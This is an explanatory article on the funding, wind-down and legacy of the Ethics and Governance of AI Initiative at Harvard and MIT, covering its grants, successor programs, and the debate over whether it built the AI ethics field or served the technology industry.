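# The end and legacy of the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

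## What the initiative was and when it ended

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a pooled philanthropic fund and research program run jointly by the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard and the MIT Media Lab. Its backers launched it in January 2017 to fund work on how artificial intelligence affects fairness, justice and public information. It gave out about $23 million, made its last new awards in 2019, and effectively ended when the last of those grants ran out in 2022. Nobody seems to have announced its closing, and the Berkman Klein Center's project page, *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative*, still describes it in the present tense.

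Most of what outsiders can know about the initiative's finances comes from an evaluation that Etulain, Barry and Horváth wrote in 2022 for the consultancy Caribou Digital. The Miami Foundation, which managed the fund's money, commissioned the evaluation and gave them access to the files.

### Who paid, and for what

Omidyar Network (2017) announced the $27 million fund on January 10, 2017. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, each pledged $10 million. The Knight Foundation, a major funder of journalism, pledged $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta, founder of the Raptor Group, each pledged $1 million. The backers expected the fund to grow as others joined.

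They said they worried that engineers and companies were shaping, largely on their own, a technology that already influenced which news people saw and which loans they could get. They wanted social scientists, lawyers, philosophers and "faith leaders" to help shape it too. In their joint proposal of April 2017, quoted by Etulain and colleagues, the two centers described the problem more precisely. They wrote that people who knew how to build AI systems had little contact with people who understood the legal and social consequences, and that a small group of experts knew far more about these "black box" systems than the public living with them. They proposed a mix of research, prototypes, training and public education, along with many meetings.

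Sources give three different totals for the fund. The $27 million is the sum of the pledges at launch. Etulain and colleagues put the money raised at $26 million. They list the same amounts for Hoffman, Knight and Hewlett, and attribute the Omidyar money to Luminate, which the Omidyar Group founded. They omit Pallotta, whose $1 million pledge accounts for the difference. The MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*, which announced the first grants in July 2017, still included him among the funders. The September 2018 rules of a grant competition, in the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's *AI and the News*, name only the other four. Neither list that omits him comes with an explanation, so it is unclear whether he withdrew the pledge or something else happened to it.

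The third figure, $23,325,884, is what the fund awarded. Etulain and colleagues do not itemize the remaining $2,674,116, about a tenth of the money raised. The director's pay, the Miami Foundation's administration and the evaluation itself may account for most of it, though this is a guess.

### Who decided, and who got the money

The Miami Foundation was a fiscal manager that already handled money for Knight and other organizations. According to the Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ*, it took on the daily administration so that the fund could concentrate on research. The pooled money was therefore held outside both universities.

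Knight's FAQ lists eight principals of the fund. Hoffman, Omidyar and Knight's president, Alberto Ibargüen, came from the funders. Four others worked at the two anchor institutions, which would receive most of the money. They included the Media Lab's director, Joichi (Joi) Ito, and Berkman Klein's co-founder Jonathan Zittrain. The eighth was Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland.

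In October 2017 the fund gained an 18-member steering committee, with six voting members, to advise on procedure and the choice of grantees. The committee hired a director, Tim Hwang, who coordinated project selection with the two centers and oversaw every grant. VentureBeat reported that Hwang had spent the previous two years leading work on AI in Google's public policy arm. Before the committee existed, the fund had already committed close to a third of all the money it would ever award. Omidyar Network (2017) announced this first $7.6 million on July 10.

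The awards went out through three channels, which Etulain and colleagues total as follows. The percentages are worked out from their sums.

| Channel | Recipients | Awards | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants | The two anchor institutions | 5 | $14,482,436 | 62% |
| Network grants | Outside organizations, found through contacts | 29 | $8,093,448 | 35% |
| AI and the News Challenge | Winners of an open call | 7 | $750,000 | 3% |
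| Total | | 41 | $23,325,884 | 100% |

Berkman Klein received $8,314,773 of the annual grants and the Media Lab $6,167,663, together 62 percent of the total. The two anchors' share was higher at the start, when they received $5.9 million of the first $7.6 million, or 78 percent. Seven outside organizations divided the rest, among them the research institutes AI Now and Data & Society in New York and the digital rights group Access Now in Brussels. In later rounds, a larger share went to other organizations. These included other Harvard programs, which received roughly $1.3 million according to the project list, $700,000 of it for the Shorenstein Center, which studied media manipulation. Counting those programs, Harvard and MIT, both in Cambridge, Massachusetts, received about 68 percent.

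The network grants had no application process. Hwang and the anchor institutions looked for work to fund among people they knew, and they moved fast, with what Etulain and colleagues call a "Silicon Valley mindset." The sums varied widely. WeRobot, a conference, got $20,000, while The Markup, a newsroom that investigates how powerful institutions use technology, got $750,000 to start up, as much as the entire open competition awarded.

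The AI and the News Challenge was the only time the initiative took open applications. At launch, Knight had said that no open call was planned. Applications ran from September 12 to October 12, 2018, with decisions due by early February and a public announcement in March 2019, so the challenge is usually dated 2019. It was open to early-stage ideas on AI and the news, and grants were expected to be $75,000 to $200,000 each. Seven entries in the evaluation's project list fit this description and total exactly $750,000. They range from $75,000 for Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking outlet, to $150,000 for MuckRock, which helps reporters obtain and sort public records.

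### How it wound down

The initiative ended in stages, beginning with its core. The Media Lab had annual grants for 2017 and 2018 only, and Berkman Klein had one more, for 2019. Across all channels, Etulain and colleagues record nine new grants in 2017, 15 in 2018, 14 in 2019 and none after that, with the date of one grant unknown. Because earlier projects were still going, 2019 was the busiest year, with 32 projects running at once.

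Hwang had left by then, or was leaving. *AI Is Tricky*, an interview on UT Austin's website dated September 24, 2019, introduces him as the "former director". The Media Lab filed its last report to the fund in February 2020, and Berkman Klein filed its last in May.

Only outside grants remained. The Seattle Times submitted its final report, on its year of AI coverage, in June 2020, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, submitted one on its court work in July 2021. In October 2021, New America, a think tank, submitted one on its studies of Chinese technology policy, and Hwang submitted one on COGSEC, an online conference about investigating disinformation. The project list shows $400,000 for this event beside both Hwang's name and that of the University of Texas at Austin. This may be a single shared grant, since two grants of that size would push the list well past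 the evaluation's own total. One grant lasted into 2022, apparently the Oxford Internet Institute's, since Etulain and colleagues mention that the institute's project was due to run until that year.

The initiative therefore has two end dates. The research program at Harvard and MIT and its fund for new grants were over by the spring of 2020. The Miami Foundation still had existing grants to administer for another two years, so *Evaluation of the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, a summary page by the consultancy Caribou, describes the initiative as "active until 2022." Although 2022 is correct for the grants, 2020 is more useful for anyone asking when the initiative stopped shaping its field.

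### Whether the Epstein scandal ended it

Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, one of the initiative's two anchor institutions, resigned from MIT on September 7, 2019, during the last year of new awards. Days earlier he had acknowledged taking $525,000 for the lab and $1.2 million for his own investment funds from Jeffrey Epstein, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Director of MIT Media Lab resigns after outcry*. Epstein, a financier, had been convicted in 2008 of soliciting a minor and arrested in July 2019 on sex trafficking charges. Ito left the Knight Foundation's board the same afternoon he resigned from MIT, "effective immediately" in the foundation's words, which Alliance magazine reproduces. He also gave up his seats at the MacArthur Foundation and the New York Times Company, and MIT's president ordered an outside investigation, as PBS reported.

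People still dispute how far Ito was at fault. A New Yorker article described an effort to keep Epstein's name out of the lab's official records. Ito (2026) replies that senior MIT administrators approved the donations and themselves asked for them to be recorded anonymously. He adds that the investigators' report of January 2020 found no breach of law or policy on his part.

The scandal was linked to the initiative through Ito and Hoffman. Ito was a principal of the fund, ran one of its anchor institutions and was a trustee of one of its funders. Hoffman, who had put in $10 million, first met Epstein through fundraising for the Media Lab, according to Fortune (2025). Hoffman has said that their contact was limited to fundraising and had ended by March 2018. Documents that the US Justice Department later released suggest a longer and more personal acquaintance, according to Bloomberg Government's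 *How Jeffrey Epstein Used Reid Hoffman to Court Big Tech's Elite* (2026). Epstein does not appear on any list of the fund's donors.

So there was a possible motive for closing the fund, but the dates only weakly support it. The Media Lab's last annual grant was for 2018, before Epstein's arrest made his donations to MIT a public matter, and the Challenge had chosen its winners by spring 2019. Most of the money was gone by September.

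The record does not rule out that the scandal cost the Media Lab a third year of funding. Berkman Klein received a third annual grant and the Media Lab did not, but Etulain and colleagues give only the year of that grant, not the month. Berkman Klein signed its first grant agreement on September 18, 2017, and reported on its second year in September 2019. If the third year began on the same schedule, the decision to fund only Berkman Klein came in the weeks when Ito was losing his position. It is just as possible that the steering committee had decided months earlier, or that the lab had not asked for a third grant.

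Nobody with direct knowledge has said in print that the scandal ended the initiative. The person most likely to say so was a former graduate researcher in Ito's group, whose essay in The Intercept, *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), appeared three months after the resignation. It recounts Ito's ties to Epstein and criticizes the fund for its closeness to the technology industry, but does not say that the fund was closing. Ito's 2026 statement does not mention the initiative. Etulain and colleagues interviewed Ito in January 2022, and their account of the ending does not mention Epstein. There is a plausible way the scandal could have contributed, but the present evidence shows only that it coincided with the initiative's end.

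A more mundane explanation fits the figures better, which is that the fund had spent its money. By the end of 2019 it had committed about 90 percent of what it raised. At least one contribution was short-term by design. *The Miami Foundation*, an entry in the Hewlett Foundation's grants database, shows a single payment of $1 million with a 12-month term. The further donors the founders had expected in 2017 never appeared in the funder lists, which got shorter.

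None of the four wealthy backers appears to have published a reason for letting the fund run out. Etulain and colleagues come closest to an official account. They write that the Miami Foundation and its partners sought an evaluation as the initiative "neared the end of its funding," but they take the ending for granted. Their recommendations are for funders who might one day start something similar, and they don't discuss replenishing this fund.

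## Where its programs and staff went, and what Berkman Klein kept

By late 2026 the Berkman Klein Center had closed or converted the main educational programs it ran under the initiative. The center still works on AI. It now employs its own AI scientist and holds several AI events a month during term, but most of this work began years after the initiative's money ran out. Less survived at the Media Lab, but several of the outside projects continued by finding new funders or moving to other universities.

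### From AI to disinformation to social media

Assembly, a program in which professionals from different fields studied a problem and built projects together, began before the initiative. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Assembly* page, the call for a pilot went out in July 2016, and a first cohort of 17 people was chosen that December. The pilot dealt with digital security. Berkman Klein and the Media Lab devoted the next two rounds, in 2018 and 2019, to AI. According to the center's *2018-2019 Annual Report* (2020), the 19 participants in 2019 came from Google, DeepMind, the US Navy and elsewhere. Over three months they built projects and held discussions with Zittrain and Ito. As a result, one participant was moving into a full-time job as an ethicist at his company.

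Techtopia, which started in fall 2018, did something similar for Harvard students. It took 17 of 80 applicants, from nine of the university's schools, and had them work in groups with faculty advisers. One group studied how local governments buy automated decision systems.

In August 2019 the center announced Assembly: Disinformation, a new program that combined three existing ones. Techtopia became its student fellowship, and the original Assembly became its fellowship for professionals. The Berklett Cybersecurity project apparently became the Assembly Forum, where senior people from internet platforms, government, universities and civil society met under a rule against attributing remarks. The Media Lab was no longer a partner.

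The Berkman Klein Center's *Assembly* website credits the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund with supporting the program, so the initiative was still paying for it after its main topic was no longer AI. The new topic was close to the initiative's earlier work. The initiative had always covered AI's effects on public information, and its researchers at Harvard had already helped produce *Network Propaganda*, a 2018 book about online media and the 2016 presidential election.

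Assembly included AI projects again in 2021, its final year, when the center mostly invited earlier participants to return. The Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Assembly announces 2021 Assembly Fellowship cohort* (2021) lists 20 fellows in five teams, three of which worked on AI. AI Blindspot, formed in 2019, helped people spot how automated decisions might harm vulnerable groups. The Data Nutrition Project, from 2018, designed a label to show what a dataset contains before anyone trains a model on it. EqualAIs, also from 2018, made a digital mask for photos to defeat facial recognition. The other two teams worked on privacy and on a database of disinformation campaigns. Some Assembly projects had received small grants from an "accelerator" fund, for which the initiative provided $60,000.

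By then Assembly had supported more than 100 participants and almost 20 projects. In July 2021 its coordinator, Zenzele Best, published a retrospective, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Five Years of Assembly* (2021) quotes. The center moved on to a new venture, the Institute for Rebooting Social Media.

Sources differ on how much of Assembly went into the institute. Etulain and colleagues, citing an email from Zittrain, write that the institute had incorporated it. Assembly's website describes "transitioning to a new initiative" that would build on its ideas and networks. The institute's closing publication, the Berkman Klein Center's *Reboot Rebuild Reimagine* (2026), says only that the institute was "inspired by" Assembly.

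The facts support something close to the first version. Zittrain led Assembly and co-directed the institute, which ran an "RSM Assembly Fellowship" with the same mix of researchers, entrepreneurs and people from industry. But the fellowship was only one of the institute's three core programs, had 13 fellows in all, and focused on social media. At least some of the money was new. Cho reported in *Harvard's Berkman Klein Center Receives $2 Million From Knight Foundation* that Knight, one of the initiative's original backers, was paying for research on disinformation and the regulation of platforms.

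The institute was a three-year "pop-up" and has now closed too. Its work passed to the Applied Social Media Lab, which the center launched in October 2023. James Mickens, who co-directed the institute with Zittrain, says the two are similar but the lab mostly hires software engineers. The initiative's best-known program thus led, through the institute, to a lab that exists today, but hardly any of the work after 2021 was about the ethics of AI.

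### The policy clinic, the attorneys general and the courses

The annual report for 2018–19 also promised an AI policy clinic that would draw on the initiative's "vital contacts and contributions." The clinic probably became the BKC Policy Practice, which the Berkman Klein Center describes as helping governments, nonprofits and companies turn principles into practice. In December 2020 the Policy Practice on AI hosted an expert review of Colombia's draft ethical framework for AI, with a focus on young people, and the center published a summary the following month. The center says a separate strand dealt with the digital response to the pandemic.

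beSpacific's *AI Policy and Research Clinic* quotes the center's account of another candidate, its virtual clinic with the city of Helsinki and Saidot, a company working on AI transparency. A dozen early-career scholars examined the use of AI in Helsinki's vocational schools. The clinic's name is closer to the one in the annual report, but it belonged to an international research project on the ethics of digitalization. The Policy Practice fits the original plan better because it was the center's own program and began soon afterward. Still, this link is inferred from timing and purpose, and the plan may have influenced both. The center now lists the Policy Practice as a past project.

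So is the AGTech Forum, a series of closed meetings at Harvard Law School for state attorneys general and their staff. The rationale was that these officials enforce consumer protection and civil rights law but lack the technical expertise of federal agencies. The forum first covered privacy and cybersecurity, and the initiative added AI. Harvard Law School's *The Law and the Digital World* describes one two-day meeting that drew officials from 23 offices, and Etulain and colleagues count 36 offices over four meetings.

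The Berkman Klein Center's *AGTech Forum* page lists the series as a past project. The center was still covering the topic in March 2026, when it hosted a lunchtime talk on the states' role in regulating technology with James Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). The talk did not revive the series' multi-day training for officials.

Zittrain and Ito taught a course together, "Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in AI," and Berkman Klein offered two seminars, "Compliance and Computation" in 2017 and "AI and the Law" in 2018. Etulain and colleagues found in 2022 that none of the three still seemed to be offered. Harvard has since had a new course, "Agentic AI and the Law," which covers a newer technology, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

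### What the center does on AI now

The initiative's most visible remnant is its name, which in late November 2026 was still the title of the Berkman Klein Center's main page on AI research, *Ethics and Governance of AI*. The page's introduction pointed readers to a review of "our first two and half years of work." The name has become a heading for everything the center does on AI, and most of the recent entries among the page's 229 items have no evident connection to the initiative.

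Two of the newest examples are a research project on AI and youth safety, which the center launched in July 2026, and a framework for identifying AI agents and holding someone accountable for them, which its faculty released in November and explained by comparing agents to dogs ("Pomeranian or Wolf?"). The center's Youth and Media team had produced a report in 2019, with support from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, that informed UNICEF's guidance on AI for children. But the center announced the youth safety project as new, seven years later. The framework concerns a kind of system that was not yet in general use when the initiative was making grants.

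The same goes for the Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and the Law, which the law school and Berkman Klein were launching together in 2023, according to The Harvard Crimson. Despite the similar name, it had different directors, the law professors Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein.

Two smaller things can more plausibly be traced directly to the initiative. One is the AI practice of the Cyberlaw Clinic, where Harvard law students do unpaid legal work for clients. The clinic describes much of this practice as closely tied to research that the initiative's fund supported at Harvard and MIT, including work on the software that courts use to inform bail and sentencing decisions. The description is undated and may be several years old.

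metaLAB, an arts and technology group at Harvard, used the initiative's money for a series called AI + Art, which Etulain and colleagues credit with ten projects and more than 45 exhibitions in 11 countries. In 2023 metaLAB began the AI Pedagogy Project for teachers, and in February 2024 Berkman Klein advertised an AI pedagogy workshop for educators feeling "challenged, or inspired, or overwhelmed" by the technology. The pedagogy work had a similar aim to the art series, explaining AI to people outside the field, but it began long after Berkman Klein's last annual grant.

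The center, which is celebrating its thirtieth anniversary, has committed more firmly to AI. In June 2025 the Berkman Klein Center (2025) named Alex Pascal, who had worked on technology governance and national security, as executive director. A month later the Berkman Klein Center (2025) announced its first chief AI scientist, Josh Joseph, who is to develop new tests for AI systems and build up research within the center. That December it published work on a dashboard, built with another Harvard lab, for looking inside language models. Berkman Klein had relied on the Media Lab for much of the engineering under the initiative, and is now trying to do more of that work in-house.

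### Where the people went

Joseph is the clearest personal link between the initiative and the center's present work. He was on the Data Nutrition Project's team in the 2021 Assembly cohort, and the initiative funded both the project and that year's Assembly program. Etulain and colleagues' list of the initiative's outputs also includes a 2018 paper on reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. One of its authors is a Joshua Joseph, very likely the same person. There is no sign that he helped run the initiative.

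Hilary Ross managed Assembly, led both of its fellowships and went on to work on the Institute for Rebooting Social Media. By February 2024, when she co-wrote a critique of the audits that European law requires of large platforms, the Berkman Klein Center was calling her an affiliate. Sarah Newman helped design the Assembly fellowships and was on the Data Nutrition Project's team while directing art and education at metaLAB.

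Urs Gasser, Berkman Klein's executive director during the initiative, still represented the center in December 2020, when he gave the keynote at its event on Colombia's AI framework. He had left by March 2024, when the center advertised that he "returns to BKC" to launch *Guardrails*, a book about guiding human decisions in the age of AI. Ryan Budish was writing for the center about the European Commission's plans for AI in June 2020. Jessica Fjeld was the lead author of "Principled AI," the center's January 2020 report on AI principles. Islamic Law Blog's *Cyberlaw* identifies her as assistant director of the Cyberlaw Clinic at the time of an event about the report. All three therefore kept working on the initiative's subject at least until its research program ended.

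Tim Hwang, the fund's former director, shifted his focus to disinformation, as Assembly had. His online conference COGSEC drew 874 people in 2021, including researchers, journalists, activists and government staff.

Others took what they had learned to new employers. Ania Calderon, a member of the AI Blindspot team, became managing director of Data & Society and told the evaluators that Assembly had led her there. Etulain and colleagues report that some of the researchers and developers the initiative supported took jobs in government, and others at companies such as Google and Facebook. They do not say how many went to each, which would be useful to know because the fund was meant to counterbalance the industry.

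### What survived at the Media Lab

Etulain and colleagues conclude that the initiative did not lead to sustained collaboration between Berkman Klein and the Media Lab. Assembly, their main joint program, became a Harvard program in fall 2019, around the time Ito resigned.

Most of what lasted from the lab's side was published research. Iyad Rahwan's group there ran the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world judged how self-driving cars should choose between victims in an unavoidable crash. He and his colleagues published the results in *Nature* in November 2018. The lab also built or improved four of the 21 software products in the evaluation, including Gobo, which let people control how algorithms filtered their social media feeds. Etulain and colleagues had trouble telling which of the 21 were still in use by 2022.

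At least two projects with roots at the lab continued elsewhere. EqualAIs, whose website was hosted at the lab, returned for Berkman Klein's 2021 Assembly. CivilServant, which ran experiments with online communities on problems like harassment, moved to Cornell University. The lab had reported on CivilServant's early results as part of its own grant, and the project later received a separate award through Global Voices, a citizen media organization.

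### The outside projects that outlived their grants

Etulain and colleagues name several projects that grew or found new homes. The evidence for all but the Data Nutrition Project dates from 2022, so it shows that those projects survived the end of their grants but not that all of them are still running in 2026.

| Project | Award | What became of it | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Markup | $750,000 | Began publishing in 2020 and produced hundreds of articles | 2022 |
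| CivilServant | $275,000 | Became the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell | 2022 |
| DigiChina | $250,000, through New America | Moved to Stanford, with several years of funding from the Ford Foundation | 2022 |
| Data Nutrition Project | $230,000 | Became an organization with a part-time team | 2025 |
| Tattle | $100,000 | Grew from an open-source project into an organization | 2022 |
| Digital Asia Hub | $100,000 | Remained active in Hong Kong | 2022 |

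The Markup looks like the most impressive case. It used the initiative's grant to hire staff and seek more funding, and had raised $25 million by the time the grant ended in April 2019, before it had published anything. An early grant can matter more than its size suggests, because it lets founders hire people and approach larger donors, but the initiative provided only about 3 percent of the $25 million.

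A much smaller grant may have made more difference to Tattle, which builds tools for checking misinformation on Indian chat apps. One of its founders told the evaluators that they quit their full-time jobs because of the grant, and that it "made Tattle an organization."

The Data Nutrition Project has the longest record. It began as a team in the 2018 Assembly, won its own award from the initiative and returned to Assembly in 2021. Consumer Reports later supported work on its dataset label through a fellowship for team member Kasia Chmielinski. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Data Nutrition Project* (2022), a directory entry last edited in April 2025, lists the project as active, so it has outlasted the program that created it.

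Etulain and colleagues say that a few projects closed, but do not name them. A large project led by Joan Donovan at the Shorenstein Center closed later. The center's grant, the second-largest outside award of known size, had gone to work led by Donovan, whose team built a public casebook of media manipulation. Semafor's *Harvard is shutting down a disinformation research hub* reported that the university was winding down her Technology and Social Change Project. In an internal email, the center's director, Nancy Gibbs, attributed the decision entirely to a rule that every research project must be led by a full faculty member, and Donovan was not one. Donovan declined to comment to Semafor.

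## Did it build the AI ethics field or serve the technology industry?

Etulain and colleagues concluded that the initiative "fueled substantial growth" in AI ethics and governance. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had argued in December 2019 that this growth mostly served technology companies, which preferred discussion of ethics to binding law. Both claims could be true, since a fund can build a field that companies find convenient. Testing either claim requires tracing particular results to the initiative's funding, and the evidence for that is uneven.

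### What the evaluators counted

Etulain and colleagues started work in August 2021. They read more than 200 documents, mostly proposals, grant agreements and grantees' reports, and interviewed 30 people: 25 grantees, three people from the anchor institutions and two from outside organizations. They sent a survey to 37 of the 39 grantees, and eight answered. The initiative had never set out how its grants were supposed to bring about change, so the evaluators reconstructed a theory of this afterwards and judged the results against it.

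The evaluators found more than 250 publications. In a random sample of 45 academic papers, citations ranged from 0 to 985 per paper. About a third had five or fewer, and another third had 100 or more. The evaluation's summary mentions citations in the "thousands," but no paper in the sample had that many. The phrase may refer to Gordon Pennycook's team at the University of Regina in Canada, whose dozen or so papers on misinformation had more than 2,000 citations in total.

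Fourteen of the 39 grantees gave examples of informing policymakers or companies, and ten linked specific changes in law, policy or business practice to their work. Seven grantees, which had received $1,367,188 in all, reported only outputs such as papers and prototypes.

These counts depend heavily on what grantees chose to report. A group can truthfully say that it briefed a regulator who later acted, without knowing whether the regulator would have acted anyway. Mozilla, for example, reported that its fellows had contributed to Twitter's ban on political ads and Pinterest's removal of anti-vaccination links, but conceded that direct attribution was difficult. Both companies were under pressure from many sides at the time. Etulain and colleagues acknowledge that most of their examples of informing policy were "offered or inferred, rather than explicitly measured."

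The reports may also be incomplete. Companies rarely tell researchers which advice they followed, and nondisclosure agreements kept some grantees from describing what they knew.

Comparing the funded projects with similar ones that were rejected would be one way to estimate what the money changed. The initiative's design made this almost impossible, because only the small AI and the News Challenge had rejected applicants, and nobody seems to have tracked what happened to them. The remaining option is to look at individual cases and ask how much each result depended on the grant.

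### A conference and a fairness test

The initiative gave Cornell University $166,714 to help start the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), now a main venue for research on AI ethics. The organizers had been running a small annual workshop alongside the big machine learning conferences, and the grant helped them turn it into an independent event. The conference first met in February 2018 at New York University, under the name FAT*, and later became affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists.

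The conference grew quickly. More than 500 people attended the second one, according to Georgia Tech's *Fairness in Machine Learning Conference Comes to Atlanta* (2019). FAccT (2025) received 812 papers and accepted 218. FAccT (2026) received a record 985 and accepted 325.

The grant clearly helped launch the conference, but FAT* (2018) also had money from the MacArthur Foundation, Google, Facebook Research and the software company H2O.ai, and it built on several earlier workshops. With that many backers and an existing audience, the organizers would probably have started a conference without the grant, though perhaps a smaller or later one. Interest in the subject was already growing quickly. The organizers had planned to maintain an annotated bibliography of the field, but told Etulain and colleagues that within the first year of the grant this became both unnecessary and "practically impossible."

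The initiative's clearest effect on a commercial product came through the Oxford Internet Institute, which received $365,000. In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) argue that European courts judge discrimination case by case, so no fixed statistical rule can decide whether an AI system is fair. They still think judges and developers need a common starting point, so they propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity (CDD).

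CDD measures whether a disadvantaged group makes up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people accepted. It makes this comparison within each relevant subgroup and then averages the results, giving larger subgroups more weight. In symbols, CDD = (1/n) Σ nᵢDDᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of people in subgroup i, DDᵢ is the disparity in that subgroup, and n is the total number of people.

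Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a university, which accepts 32 of the women and 68 of the men. Women are then 68 percent of those rejected and 32 percent of those accepted, a gap of 36 points. Suppose also that the university has two departments, one that accepts a fifth of its applicants and one that accepts four-fifths, and that each accepts women and men at the same rate. If 80 of the women and 20 of the men applied to the first department and everyone else applied to the second, the gap within each department is zero, and so is the CDD. The overall gap comes from where people applied. That might still be unfair, but it is a different problem, and someone has to decide whether it is right to adjust for department.

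Amazon added the measure to SageMaker Clarify, a tool that lets its cloud customers test their data and models for bias. According to Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability*, Sanjiv Das, a finance professor working with the team that developed Clarify, found the paper while reviewing the literature, and its measure became his favorite metric in the product. Chris Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later joined Amazon, but the company's account credits the measure's adoption to Das's reading.

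The paper's influence on the tool is well documented. The grant's influence on the paper is less certain, because the authors also thank the British Academy, the Omidyar Group and a British research council. It is also unclear how much effect the tool had, because Amazon's account doesn't include how many customers run the test or what they do when it finds a disparity.

### Local bans and international principles

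In June 2018 the initiative announced a two-year, $500,000 grant to the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group. Hwang wrote in *AI Initiative to Partner with the ACLU of Massachusetts on Accountable AI* that the project would develop legal ways for communities "to say no" to surveillance technology, predictive policing and similar systems. The ACLU used the money to hire a policy counsel, Emiliano Falcon-Morano, and in 2019 began a campaign against government use of face surveillance.

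Etulain and colleagues credit the campaign with seven local bans in one passage of their evaluation and eight in another. The numbers differ because the ACLU counted seven in its survey response of November 1, 2021, and Worcester's city council passed another the following month (GBH, 2021). The others were in Boston, Brookline, Cambridge, Easthampton, Northampton, Somerville and Springfield. Together they covered almost 1.5 million people, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. The evaluation's summary also refers to "the ban on face surveillance technology in Massachusetts," but there was no statewide ban. At the end of 2021, the state had only limited rules on police use.

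People outside the ACLU also thought its work mattered. The Harvard Crimson reported that the councilor who proposed Cambridge's ban thanked the group for its support. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), also one of the initiative's grantees, credited the ACLU's "tireless efforts" and activists around the country for Boston's ban.

Of the four cases examined here, this is the one where the grant most plausibly changed the law. Eight bans in one state within three years took sustained work by paid staff, and the ACLU can name the person it hired with the initiative's money. Some of the places that passed them might still have acted without the grant. San Francisco had already passed a ban, and ACLU's *Somerville Becomes First East Coast City to Ban Government Use of Face* presents Somerville's ban as part of a national campaign.

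The weakest claim is that Berkman Klein influenced the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries. Etulain and colleagues report that the center's guidance to an OECD expert group "resulted in" principles that 42 countries adopted. Their source is the center's own interim report of January 2019, but the countries did not adopt the principles until May, so the report may show that the center gave advice but not that the advice made a difference. Such expert groups also hear from many governments, companies and academics.

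The center's "Principled AI" study came out in January 2020, too late to shape the OECD's text, though the research behind it may have informed the advice. It compared 36 sets of AI principles and found eight recurring themes, such as privacy and accountability, which made it a useful reference for anyone drafting new principles. Etulain and colleagues list it among the center's outputs but don't link it to any specific policy change.

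### The charge that "ethical AI" was a lobbying strategy

Ochigame worked on AI ethics in Ito's group for 14 months and quit in August 2019, just after Ito first apologized for his ties to Epstein. In the essay for The Intercept, Ochigame describes three ways to regulate a technology. Governments can leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that do little harm to profits, or restrict or ban the technology. Ochigame argues that technology firms accept voluntary principles and mild technical rules but oppose real restrictions, and that "ethical AI" gave them a respectable way to defend this position.

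Facial recognition is the main example. While several cities were banning government use of it, Microsoft lobbied in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. Ochigame adds that large firms may even prefer such laws to no regulation, since they can afford compliance teams more easily than smaller rivals.

The essay connects the initiative to this strategy in several ways. Hoffman, one of its two main backers, sat on Microsoft's board, and Hwang had come from Google. Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored the conference that became FAccT. Ochigame also writes that companies often cited research the fund had supported when they announced fairness tools and ethical principles.

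The most detailed evidence concerns pretrial risk scores, which estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again if released. A California measure, S.B. 10, would have replaced cash bail with a system that relied more on these scores. In November 2018 the Partnership on AI, a group founded by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, asked its academic members, including the Media Lab, to contribute to a statement on how the state should implement the measure.

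Ochigame and three colleagues objected to the draft. Their research had led them to oppose the scores altogether, partly because arrests and convictions reflect whom the police choose to pursue and are a poor guide to how people behave. They thought the draft treated the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. The final version noted that many experts believe nobody should be jailed on a score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession." The colleagues urged Ito to leave the Partnership. He stayed, but complained privately to a hedge fund manager that its members "water down stuff we try to say." California voters rejected S.B. 10 in November 2020, before it took effect.

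This is good evidence about the Partnership. Access Now, one of the initiative's own grantees, added to that evidence when it resigned from the group in 2020, saying that it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes. This is weaker evidence about the initiative, which did not run the Partnership and was paying for work that contradicted the Partnership's position.

### What the fund paid for that companies opposed

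The essay praises Somerville's ban as an example of strict regulation. It does not mention that the initiative had, a year and a half earlier, given $500,000 to the ACLU of Massachusetts, which was campaigning for such bans. The Massachusetts group's director, Carol Rose, also had a profile on the Partnership on AI's website, so contact with the industry group did not stop the ACLU of Massachusetts from seeking bans.

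The initiative gave another $235,000 to EFF, which filed court briefs supporting defendants' right to examine software used against them. It won in both cases that Etulain and colleagues describe, one in a New Jersey state court and one in a federal court in Pennsylvania. The federal court ordered a company to show the defense the code of its DNA analysis software. The order legally limited the company's secrecy, which a voluntary principle could not have done.

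The initiative's researchers also publicly criticized risk scores. In *Interventions over Predictions*, a 2018 paper, Chelsea Barabas, Ito, Zittrain and two colleagues argued that the debate over whether the scores were accurate or biased missed the main problem, which was that the scores predict who will offend but reveal little about why, so they are of little help in preventing crime. They proposed using data to look for causes instead, and presented the paper at the first FAT* conference, whose sponsors included Google and Facebook.

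In Massachusetts, Berkman Klein and the Media Lab helped write a letter about a bill that would have required courts across the state to use risk scores. They asked legislators to study the pros and cons more thoroughly, and the centers reported that the legislature changed the bill accordingly. This was milder than the outright opposition Ochigame wanted, but it slowed the spread of the technology.

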